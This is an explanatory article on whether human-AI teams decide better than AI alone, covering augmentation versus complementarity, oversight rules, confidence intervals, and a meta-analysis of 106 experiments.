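# Do human-AI teams decide better than AI alone? The evidence, and how to read overlapping confidence intervals

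## What is compared when a person is added to an AI

Research on human-AI decision making studies what happens when a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system work on the same decision, as when a radiologist reads a scan that software has already read. Its experiments compare three arrangements. In *human alone*, people answer without help. In *AI alone*, the system's answer is used unchanged. A *team* is any arrangement in which both contribute to the answer, even if the person only glances at the AI's suggestion and clicks "accept".

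In a hypothetical example, a newspaper's fact-checkers must sort 1,000 claims into true and false. They sort 750 correctly on their own, and an AI system working alone sorts 880 correctly. When other, equally skilled fact-checkers see the AI's verdict on each claim before giving their own, they sort 840 correctly.

The company that sells the system can report that it cuts the fact-checkers' errors by more than a third, from 250 to 160. A manager who wants to save on salaries can report that the fact-checkers raise the system's errors by a third, from 120 to 160. "AI helps people" and "people make the AI worse" are both true in this newsroom, because the first claim compares the team with the people alone and the second compares it with the AI alone.

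Real experiments produce the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The team was right 69% of the time, 14 points more than the people alone (55%) but 4 points less than the AI alone (73%). The experimenters also ran a task with photographs of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. In that task, the people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, so the team did better than either the people or the AI alone.

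### Augmentation and complementarity

H, A and T stand for the accuracy of the human alone, the AI alone and the team. *Augmentation* means that T is greater than H. *Complementarity* means that T is greater than both H and A, or T > max(H, A). Vaccaro and colleagues call complementarity "human-AI synergy", and Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call it "complementary team performance". Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write it as two conditions, team above human and team above AI, which makes clear that a study can check one and not the other.

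Augmentation matters when deciding whether to give people the tool. If the newspaper only publishes verdicts made by a person, it will keep its fact-checkers either way. They score 84% with the system and 75% without it, so the newspaper should buy it. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this comparison where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not align with human values. Complementarity matters when deciding whether to keep people in the process if the AI could do the job by itself. The fact-checkers score 84% with the system, but the system scores 88% by itself, so on accuracy alone the newspaper would do better to let the system's verdicts stand.

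In the newsroom, any team score above 75% and up to 88% counts as augmentation without complementarity. This range is as wide as the AI's lead over the people, so it grows as the AI improves. A team then has more room to beat the unaided people while scoring lower than the AI alone, which makes a finding of augmentation less informative about the person's value. Where people are the stronger member, as with the birds, there is no such range, because a team that beats the people has also beaten the AI.

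Complementarity has limits as a goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it is a relative standard, so an unskilled person and a bad model can meet it by doing slightly better together than either does alone. It also takes no account of the size or cost of the gain. A newsroom team that got 881 claims right would qualify, even if the one extra claim cost a month of salaries. A team's overall score can also improve while its decisions get worse for one group of people. Computing any of the three scores requires knowing the right answers, so an organisation has to use past or specially checked cases to find out whether its reviewers help.

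### Decision tasks, human review and routing

The newsroom faces a *decision task*, a choice among a fixed set of options, such as true or false, or approve or refuse. Writing the article that reports the verdict would be open-ended creation, where there are no fixed options and quality is a matter of degree. About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues gathered for their 2024 review came from decision tasks. These tasks suit the three-way comparison because one answer key can score all three arrangements.

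"Team" covers two ways of working. Under *human review*, a person sees the AI's answer or advice and makes the final decision. The newspaper's fact-checkers work this way, as did more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 review. Under *routing*, a rule gives each case either to the AI or to a person, often according to how confident the AI is. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used routing, which they call "hybridization", to check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by an AI. People supplied the verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the AI's verdict was used for the other 1,638.

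The two designs expose different decisions to human influence. In the newsroom, a reviewer can overturn any of the 1,000 verdicts, including the 880 correct ones. If a rule sent only the 150 least certain claims to the fact-checkers, they could neither introduce errors into the other 850 verdicts nor correct any there. Campagner and colleagues describe routing as delegation, since only one party produces each final judgment, and contrast it with arrangements in which someone has to combine two judgments about the same case. A team's score is hard to interpret without knowing which design the experimenters used. An AI developer can also combine the two, using a rule to select the hard cases and giving the people who receive them some help from the AI.

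### Oversight rules and the missing baseline

Legislators and companies widely require human review of AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and to remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated *Article 14*, these duties begin on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The article does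 not require anyone to measure whether the system decides better with an overseer than without one.

In the United States, the prospect of human review can affect whether clinical software counts as a medical device. A statute excludes certain decision-support software from that category, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on the exclusion. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software is intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. This condition concerns the software's intended purpose, and whether clinicians who can review the basis actually catch the errors is an empirical question.

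AI developers impose similar terms on their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, prohibit automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas such as medicine, credit and employment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires customers to have a qualified person "meaningfully review" a high-risk recommendation, with authority to change it, before anyone acts on it. Anthropic exempts a few decisions that wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim. That exemption fits the aim of protecting people from harm and keeping someone answerable for it better than the sole aim of accuracy, since a wrongly paid claim is also an error.

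A finding that reviewers lower average accuracy would not by itself show that these rules are mistaken, but it would weaken one common reason for them, the belief that adding a person improves decisions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) calls it misleading to assume that systems combining human and machine are inherently superior. It defines "meaningful" oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Taken literally, this means that showing oversight is meaningful requires comparing the decisions made under it with those of the AI alone.

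Researchers often omit the comparison as well. Hemmer and colleagues note that studies showing teams ahead of unaided people have often not analysed whether the teams also beat the AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report an automated review of experiments with generative AI, dated 26 October 2026. It contains 1,955 comparisons of teams with people alone, and the experimenters had also scored the AI by itself for only 171 of them, under 9%. On average, the teams did better than people alone but, in that small subset, worse than the better of the person and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the subset may not resemble the rest, so nobody knows how the teams would have compared with the AI in the other 1,784 cases. The omission is hard to excuse in a task like the newsroom's, because the AI has already given a verdict on every claim and scoring those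 verdicts against the answer key takes a few minutes.

### How far chance can move a score

Even a study that measures all three arrangements yields only estimates. The 1,000 claims are a sample of those the fact-checkers might have seen, and another 1,000 would include a few more easy claims or a few more tricky ones. The scores would then shift slightly even if nothing else changed, which is called *sampling variation*.

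The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling. For a proportion p measured on n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). The AI's 88% on 1,000 claims has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12/1,000), or about one percentage point. A *95% confidence interval* extends roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If researchers repeated the study many times and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

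| Arrangement | Correct out of 1,000 | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 750 | 1.4 points | 72.3% to 77.7% |
| Team | 840 | 1.2 points | 81.7% to 86.3% |
| AI alone | 880 | 1.0 point | 86.0% to 90.0% |

The intervals for the team and the AI overlap slightly, which does not settle whether their scores differ. To judge that, the newspaper needs an interval for the difference, the team's score minus the AI's. Suppose for simplicity that the two scores came from separate samples of 1,000 claims each. The standard error of the difference is then √(1.03² + 1.16²), about 1.55 points, and the 95% interval around the four-point loss runs from a loss of 1.0 to 7.0 points. If the team and the AI judged the same claims, the proper calculation would compare their results claim by claim.

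A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the two arrangements were equally accurate. By convention, researchers call a result *statistically significant* when its p-value is below 0.05, so the newspaper's four-point loss, with a p-value of about 0.01, is significant. The p-value is not the probability that the team and the AI are equally good, and it doesn't measure how much the gap matters. Jain and colleagues, for example, reported p = 0.012 for a gap of only 1.6 points, between 89.3% for routing and 87.7% for their AI alone. Whether 1.6 points justifies hiring the people who rated those 280 sentences depends on how much an error costs.

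*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. If the team's true accuracy is 84% and the AI's is 88%, a study with two separate samples of 1,000 claims each has about a 73% chance of finding a significant difference. With 200 claims in each sample, the chance falls to about 21%. Roughly four in five studies of that size would find no significant difference between the team and the AI, even though human review in the newsroom led to 40 fewer correct verdicts per 1,000 claims.

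## How a team can beat its better member

Human review in the newsroom reduced the number of correct verdicts by 40 per 1,000 claims. The fact-checkers could have done this by overturning 40 of the AI's correct verdicts and correcting none of its mistakes, or by overturning 140 and correcting 100. In the first case, their review contributes nothing and the newspaper could drop it. In the second, they find most of the AI's 120 mistakes, and the newspaper would gain a lot by getting them to leave the correct verdicts alone. Accuracy is the same in both cases, so the newspaper would have to count the changes claim by claim to tell them apart.

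### Corrections and introduced errors

A *correction* is a case that the AI alone gets wrong and the team gets right. An *introduced error* is a case that the AI alone gets right and the team gets wrong. On all other cases the AI and the team are both right or both wrong. Let c be the share of corrections, e the share of introduced errors and b the share that both get right. The AI's accuracy is then A = b + e and the team's is T = b + c. Subtracting one from the other gives

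T − A = c − e.

This identity holds however people think or use the AI, as long as every answer is either right or wrong. A team beats the AI alone if it corrects more errors than it introduces, and the same two counts can be used to test whether the difference is significant when the team and the AI answer the same cases. The same subtraction, with the person's answers in place of the AI's, shows whether the team beats the person.

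Suppose the newspaper moves on to 1,000 harder claims. The AI alone gets 800 right and the fact-checkers alone get 700 right, including 100 of the 200 that the AI misses.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

An editor who always knew whose verdict to take would get 900 claims right. This 90% is the *ceiling under perfect selection*, which equals the AI's accuracy plus the share of cases where only the person is right. Real reviewers fall short of it. A reviewer who corrects 60 AI errors but introduces 40 new ones brings the team to 82%. Another who also corrects 60 but introduces 80 brings it to 78%. Both teams beat the unaided fact-checkers' 70%, but only the first beats the AI's 80%. A newspaper that logged only the AI mistakes its reviewers caught would rate the two reviewers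 equally, because each caught 60.

The ceiling depends on how often the two members are wrong on the same cases, which can't be calculated from their separate accuracies. With an AI at 80% and a person at 70%, it can range from 80%, if the person is wrong on everything the AI misses, to 100%, if the person is right on all of it. If the person's mistakes were independent of the AI's, the person would get 70% of the AI's misses right, and the ceiling would be 94%.

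A team that only chooses between the person's answer and the AI's cannot fix cases that both got wrong, but a team that can reach a new answer may fix some of them. Hemmer and colleagues give a hypothetical set of 25 cases in which the AI makes 13 errors and the person makes 15, with 5 in common. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would leave those 5 errors. But a radiologist who suspects a malignant tumour and an AI that finds no cancer might compare their reasoning and conclude that the tumour is benign, which neither had proposed. The team in the example corrects 3 of the 5 shared errors by reaching new answers like this. It also corrects 3 of the AI's errors by taking the person's answer and replaces 2 of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, so it ends with 9 errors, 4 fewer than the AI alone.

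### Counts from seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues tabulated the outcomes of individual decisions in seven studies of medical diagnosis. In all seven, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. The numbers of corrections and introduced errors can be read directly from the tables.

| Study | Stronger member alone | Corrections | Introduced errors | Decisions | Team minus AI |
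|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | AI | 203 | 249 | 1,548 | −3.0 points |
| Heart traces (ECG) | AI | 72 | 102 | 840 | −3.6 points |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | AI | 414 | 702 | 5,149 | −5.6 points |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | AI | 339 | 360 | 4,480 | −0.5 points |
| Endoscopy, colitis | Clinicians | 546 | 360 | 4,336 | +4.3 points |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | Clinicians | 1,199 | 424 | 10,580 | +7.3 points |
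| Spinal X-ray | Clinicians | 55 | 25 | 288 | +10.4 points |

In the three studies where the clinicians were the stronger member, the team also beat the clinicians, by 1.6 to 9.4 points. In the four where the AI was stronger, the team did worse than the AI.

The main problem in the four losses was under-reliance, the rejection of good advice, though Campagner and colleagues blame a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it. By their own counts, under-reliance led to at least five times as many lost right answers as over-reliance in all four studies. The knee radiologists, for example, ended with the right answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were initially right and the AI was wrong, but with the wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were initially wrong and the AI was right.

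In the X-ray study, clinicians also sometimes abandoned an answer that they and the AI had both given, which is surprising when there are only two options. They switched to the right answer in 10 of the 14 decisions where both had been wrong, and to the wrong answer in 16 of the 177 where both had been right.

### Why a more accurate AI is harder to improve

In a two-option task, overriding the AI always changes a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer overrides a share s of the AI's wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The corrections are then s(1 − A) of all cases and the introduced errors are fA. The team beats the AI if s(1 − A) is greater than fA, or

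s/f > A/(1 − A).

The newsroom reviewer who reached 82% overrode 30% of the AI's wrong verdicts (60 of 200) and 5% of its right ones (40 of 800), so the first rate was 6 times the second. When the AI is 80% accurate, a reviewer improves on it only if that ratio is above 4, so this reviewer helped. The reviewer who reached 78% had a ratio of 3 and lowered accuracy. The next table keeps the better reviewer's override rates fixed and raises the AI's accuracy.

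| AI alone | Ratio s/f that review must exceed | Team, with s = 30% and f = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 82.00% |
| 95% | 19 | 91.75% |
| 99% | 99 | 94.35% |

The same skill that raised the weakest AI's score by two points lowers the strongest AI's score by more than four and a half. When the AI is right 99% of the time, there are 99 right answers a person could wrongly override for every wrong one they could correct. Even someone who caught every mistake would lower the score by overriding more than about 1% of the right answers. The possible gain is also smaller, since perfect review could add only one point.

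For the team to beat the AI, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. Before looking at a case, the reviewer of a 99% accurate AI should put the odds of a mistake at 1 to 99, so overriding makes sense only on evidence at least 99 times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Campagner and colleagues call this condition "Human Correction". They prove that it is necessary and sufficient for complementarity if the AI is the stronger member and the team never departs from an answer both members gave. The result follows from the identity once the cases of agreement cancel out, but it doesn't predict which reviewers will meet the condition.

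In the knee study, radiologists changed 66% of the AI's wrong answers but also 20% of its right ones, a ratio of 3.3, which was below the threshold of 4.1. In the colorectal study, endoscopists changed only 42% of the wrong answers, but their ratio of 7.6 was well above their threshold of 2.7 because they changed just 5.5% of the right ones.

In practice, s and f will change as the AI improves. A better AI may make only mistakes that people cannot spot either, which lowers s. Reviewers may also come to trust it and override it less often, which lowers both. In tasks with more than two options, an override can replace one wrong answer with another, so only overrides that give the right answer count towards s.

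### Errors that differ, and a sign of who is right

A team can beat its better member only if its members make different mistakes and someone can tell, on a particular case, whose answer to take. In the harder set of claims, the AI and the fact-checkers disagree 300 times, and the AI is right in 200 of those cases. An editor who settled these disagreements by tossing a coin would correct about 50 of the AI's errors but introduce about 100 new ones, ending up at 75% accuracy, halfway between the two members. Always siding with the AI gives 80%. To do better, the editor needs some sign that the person is more likely than the AI to be right about a particular claim, such as a document that the AI has not read or a subject on which it is known to be weak.

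Hemmer and colleagues trace differences between the members to two sources, information and ability, and ran an experiment on each. For information, they had 101 people estimate the prices of 15 houses with help from an AI that predicted prices from each house's address, size and number of rooms. The AI's estimates were off by $163,080 on average. Everyone saw the same facts as the AI, and about half also saw a photograph of the house. Without the photograph, the teams' average error was $160,095, not significantly better than the AI alone. With the photograph, the error fell to $148,009, which was significantly better than the AI alone. The photograph helped the teams even though the people who saw it were much less accurate than the AI when working alone, with an average error of $200,510.

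The experiment on ability had 144 people classify 15 distorted images with help from one of two AIs. The experimenters had trained one AI in the ordinary way and the other to do well on images that people find hard. Each AI was wrong on 26.7% of the images. The person was right and the AI wrong in 6.4% of cases with the ordinary AI and 24.8% with the other. In those cases, people kept their own right answer 58% of the time with the ordinary AI and 89% with the other, presumably because the second AI's mistakes were on images they found easy. The teams' error rate was 24.7% with the ordinary AI and 14.6% with the other.

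This is strong evidence that teams benefit when their members make different errors, but it overstates the benefit an AI developer could expect. Hemmer and colleagues chose the 15 images so that the two AIs would be equally accurate on them but fail on different ones. On the full test set, the AI that complemented people was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. Making the AI's errors more different from people's had also made it less accurate overall, and the experiment does not show whether teams using it would still have done better with that higher error rate.

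### What combining two judgments can achieve

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much can be gained by statistically combining a person's judgment with a machine's. In the model, each member gives every possible answer a score. On average, the right answer scores higher than the others by an amount a, the member's ability, but the scores also contain random noise. The noise in the two members' scores has correlation ρ, which is 0 if the noise is unrelated and 1 if it is identical. Together, two equally able members perform like a single member whose ability is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as great.

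For two members who are each right 75% of the time on a two-option task, this formula gives a combined accuracy of 83% when ρ is 0, 79% when it is 0.4, 77% when it is 0.7 and 75% when it is 1. On a large set of noisy photographs, Steyvers and colleagues estimated ρ at about 0.4 between a person and a machine and about 0.7 between two people or two machines. The lower ρ explains why a person and a machine together usually beat two people or two machines. Steyvers and colleagues call this advantage "complementarity", which is different from a team beating its own better member.

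Their formula can answer the second question as well. With equally noisy scores, measured in units of that noise, the square of the pair's ability exceeds the square of the machine's by

(a_H − ρa_M)² / (1 − ρ²),

where a_H and a_M are the abilities of the human and the machine. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ happens to equal a_H/a_M. An ideal combination therefore almost always beats the better member, even if the other is far behind.

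Few reviewers could carry out that combination. They would need to know both members' abilities and the correlation, which Steyvers and colleagues' program learned from images with known answers. When ρ is greater than a_H/a_M, they would also have to subtract the weaker member's score, which is then useful mainly for estimating the noise that the two share. The people in the study also didn't interact with the machine. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, and the program did the combining. A person who has already seen the AI's answer may no longer be able to contribute an independent judgment.

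Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types instead of starting from noisy scores. They assume that the team's *loss*, a measure of error, lies between the person's and the algorithm's on each type. If the algorithm is at least as good as the person on every type, the team can't beat the algorithm on any type, or overall. Complementarity therefore requires each member to be better than the other on at least one type of case.

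The size of each member's advantage also matters. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm see two equally common types of patient, with average losses of 0.75 for the doctor and 0.50 for the algorithm. The doctor gives the algorithm three quarters of the weight on the type it handles better and one quarter on the other. If the doctor's losses on the two types are 1.00 and 0.50 and the algorithm's are 0.35 and 0.65, the team's average loss is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm's. If the losses are further apart, at 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctor and 0.20 and 0.80 for the algorithm, the same weighting lowers the team's average to 0.45, better than either member's. Patients of the second type still do worse with this team than with the doctor alone, with a loss of 0.46 instead of 0.35.

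The assumption that the team's loss lies between its members' losses can fail. If one person guesses too high and another too low, a figure in between can be closer to the truth than both. In the house-price experiment, this happened on 3 of the 15 houses, where the teams' estimates were on average more accurate than those of either the people or the AI. The clinicians who rejected a wrong diagnosis that the AI shared also did better than the assumption allows, if each decision counts as its own type.

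### Why confidence alone is not a safe guide

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that a team that always follows its more confident member can do worse than either member alone. This can happen on yes-or-no questions even if both members are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that 70% of the cases to which a member gives a 70% chance of "yes" really are "yes". They also show that if a fixed rule for turning calibrated members' probabilities into one answer never does worse than the less accurate member, whatever the task, it must in effect follow the same member every time, except when another member is completely certain.

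The construction in their proof gives a small example with 76 claims in two batches of 38. In the first batch, 7 claims are true and 31 are false. The person is certain that 28 of the false claims are false and gives each of the other ten (7 true, 3 false) a 70% chance of being true. The AI is certain that those 3 false claims are false and gives each of the other 35 (7 true, 28 false) a 20% chance of being true. Both are calibrated. But on the 7 true claims, the AI is 80% sure of "false" and the person is only 70% sure of "true", so following the more confident member gets all 7 wrong. In the second batch, the two swap roles. Over both batches, each member alone makes 10 errors and scores 86.8%, while following the more confident member leads to 14 errors and a score of 81.6%.

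Someone with records of both members' past judgments could get all 76 right, because the claim is always true when one member says 70% and the other says 20%. The rule has no information about how the two members' judgments relate to each other. Campagner and colleagues describe the theorem as covering rules that use only the members' overall accuracy, but the theorem is stronger than that, because the rule can use each member's confidence on every case.

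The theorem concerns guarantees, so it does not imply that teams usually fail. People who learn the results of their decisions can pick up the missing knowledge, and they do not have to follow a fixed rule. But many people are poorly calibrated, so their confidence is a worse guide than the theorem assumes. The exception for certainty suggests a cautious design in which one member decides and the other overrides only obvious mistakes. In terms of the override threshold, this keeps f close to zero.

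### The 2026 results

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a forecaster who knows how good their own forecasts are but has only a rough idea of how good the AI's are. They ask when the forecaster can be sure of gaining something from the AI. The answer is yes if the AI's forecasts track the truth at least a little and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as the forecaster's. If the errors do go together, a guarantee exists only when

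γ < δv,

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, and v is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. A forecaster whose errors resemble the AI's can thus count on a benefit only if the AI is good enough or their own forecasts are noisy enough. The proofs hold under the stated assumptions, which include a forecaster willing to apply a conservative formula. The baseline is the person alone, so the formula guarantees only augmentation.

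Byun and Wilder also compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. On the results of 43 social science experiments, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.22. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to −0.34 but raised the model's mean squared error from 0.0285 to 0.0351. Hemmer and colleagues found the same trade-off between difference and accuracy with images. Byun and Wilder report a much higher correlation, 0.96, on the ForecastBench forecasting questions. That figure deserves little weight, because the human forecasts there have a mean squared error of 0.514, and anyone who answered "50%" to every yes-or-no question would score 0.25.

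Two other papers from 2026 report that complementarity is impossible under broad conditions, but neither result rules out a team beating its better member. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) proves that a team which always picks one of its members' answers cannot achieve complementarity. The proof is correct, but it compares the team with the best available answer on each case. By that standard, an editor who reached the 90% ceiling in the newsroom would only have tied, despite beating the AI by ten points. Ferrario acknowledges that the usual comparison, with the better member's overall score, is also legitimate and answers a different question.

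Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use the usual comparison, but their theorem is wrong. They claim that once the correlation between two members' errors passes a threshold, no rule based on the members' answers and confidence can beat the better member. For two members who are each right 75% of the time, they put this threshold at about 0.75. But in the noisy-signal model they start from, two such members whose errors correlate at 0.79 can still reach 75.3% accuracy by adding their signals together. Their formula for the best possible team also gives 75% accuracy for two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing independent coins, when the true figure is 50%.

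## What 106 pooled experiments found

Experiments are needed to find out how often real teams beat their better member. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the journal version of their review, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which gave them 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to report scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with enough detail to work out how much participants' scores varied. Many experiments tested several kinds of AI advice or measured performance in several ways, so the 106 experiments yielded 370 comparisons. Most of them used AI that was not generative, so the review covers systems older than those now in use.

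### From 370 results to one average

The experimenters measured different things, including accuracy, size of error and quality of writing. To put these on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation:

g = J × (team's average − baseline's average) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction that shrinks the result when samples are small (by about 2% for two groups of 20 people). A positive g means the team did better than the baseline. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

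Converting g back into percentage points requires the standard deviation, s, which in this review mostly reflects how much participants differ from one another. The newsroom's team scored four points below the AI, a loss of 40 correct verdicts per 1,000. With a standard deviation of 10 points, g would be about −0.4, but if the fact-checkers were more alike and the standard deviation were 5 points, the same loss would give −0.8.

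Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model because averaging the 370 values directly would let an experiment with ten comparisons count ten times as much as an experiment with one, even though its comparisons often share the same participants. The model separates three sources of variation: chance error in each comparison, real differences between comparisons within an experiment, and real differences between experiments. Because it allows the true effect to vary, the result is an average of many different effects.

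### Four baselines and a common misstatement

The answer depends on what the team is up against. The supplement to the review gives the average for four baselines.

| Team compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Worse member | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

On average, the teams did not achieve complementarity (first row), but they did achieve augmentation by a wide margin (second row).

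Human-AI teams did much better than people alone, and they beat the worse member by more than a full standard deviation. They fell short only of whichever member was better on the task. The finding is often misreported as teams doing worse than either people or AI alone. That error comes from the paper itself, where Vaccaro and colleagues write in their discussion that the teams "performed worse than either the human alone or the AI alone", which is inconsistent with the results in their table.

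The average difference between teams and AI alone favoured the teams, though not significantly, so it is also wrong to conclude that teams generally did worse. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release for the review, comes close to that conclusion by describing teams as better than people but unable to surpass AI systems working alone.

A team can score below its better member on every task and still beat both members on average. Suppose the AI scores 90% on one task and 70% on another, the person scores 70% and 90%, and the team scores 85% on both. The team is five points behind the better member on each task, but it averages 85%, while the AI and the person each average 80%. Using the better member for each task would score 90%, but that requires knowing who is better at which. Without that knowledge, the team is the best choice if one arrangement has to be used for both tasks.

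### Which member is better alone

In 249 of the 370 comparisons, the AI alone did better than the human alone. In this group, the teams did worse than the AI, with an average g of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). In the other 121, the human alone did better, and the teams beat the human by 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed those 121 separately, the gain was 0.39.

These two groups largely explain the overall result. Weighting −0.54 and 0.46 by the number of comparisons in each group gives −0.21, close to the reported −0.23. With an even split between the groups, the same calculation would give −0.04, or almost no loss. The overall average therefore depends heavily on how often researchers happened to pair people with an AI that outperformed them. It also depends on using whichever member scored higher as the baseline, which biases the comparison against teams.

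Augmentation, the team's improvement over the human alone, was larger where the AI was stronger (0.74) than where the human was (0.40). AI therefore helped people more in the cases where, on average, the team did worse than the AI alone.

The AI was 73% accurate on both the hotel-review and bird-photograph tasks. The team did worse than the AI alone on hotel reviews, where people were less accurate than the AI, but did better than either people or the AI alone on bird photographs, where people were more accurate. Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the results can't differ because a more accurate AI is harder to improve on. The bird team was 17 points more accurate than the AI, which was wrong 27% of the time, so the team must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes.

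Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits both results, but two tasks are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, people and the AI may have made more similar mistakes on hotel reviews than on birds.

Almost all of the systems in the meta-analysis used human review. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance. Their four comparisons had an average effect of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

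In two of the three experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone, but in the third they did worse than people alone. In the first, physical therapists corrected the AI's analysis of a patient and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In the second, an AI classified the images on which it estimated it would be more reliable than a person and left the rest to people. This was 84% accurate, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI's unedited drafts and 5.8 for summaries that people wrote themselves.

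### Decision tasks and creation tasks

On decision tasks, teams did worse on average than their better member alone (g = −0.27, −0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks, such as writing a summary or answering questions in a chat, the average g was 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant (p = 0.006).

Human-AI teams did better, relative to their better member, on creation tasks than on decision tasks. This doesn't establish that they beat their better member on creation tasks, because the confidence interval for those tasks includes zero. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation; the other 336 involved decisions. MIT Sloan went further than this evidence when it told journalists that on many creative tasks the collaborations were often better than the best of humans or AI working independently.

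Vaccaro and colleagues propose that creative work divides naturally between people and AI because it often mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. Another possible explanation is that the AI was weaker relative to people on creation tasks. Teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 on those tasks but the human alone by only 0.52, which suggests that people were usually the stronger member. The results suggest that the AI was usually stronger on decision tasks, where teams beat it by 0.22 and the human by 0.65. Vaccaro and colleagues analyzed each characteristic of the experiments separately, so the apparent advantage of creation tasks may partly come from working with a weaker AI. If so, it could disappear as AI gets better at writing and drawing.

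Results also varied by type of decision task. The average was −0.53 (−0.76 to −0.31) for tasks with two options and −0.81 (−1.20 to −0.43) for tasks that asked for a number, which the review also counts as decisions. For choices among several categories, which made up more than half of the decision comparisons, the average was 0.11 (−0.17 to 0.39), so there was no clear loss. The newsroom's true-or-false verdicts are two-option tasks, on which the teams in the review did badly.

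### Applying the average to a new case

The average is little help in predicting how any particular team will perform. Vaccaro and colleagues report an *I²* of 97.7% for complementarity. *I²* is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance error in the individual comparisons, so almost all of the variation here reflects real differences between tasks, people, AI systems and ways of working. About three quarters of the variation is between experiments, and most of the rest is between comparisons within the same experiment.

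I² is a percentage, so it does not show how large those differences are, but the supplement also gives the variance of the true effects. It is 1.19, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and 1.9, and roughly two in five are above zero.

The raw counts show the same pattern. In the 315 comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the better of the human or the AI working alone in 140 (44%), and it beat the AI alone in 165 (52%).

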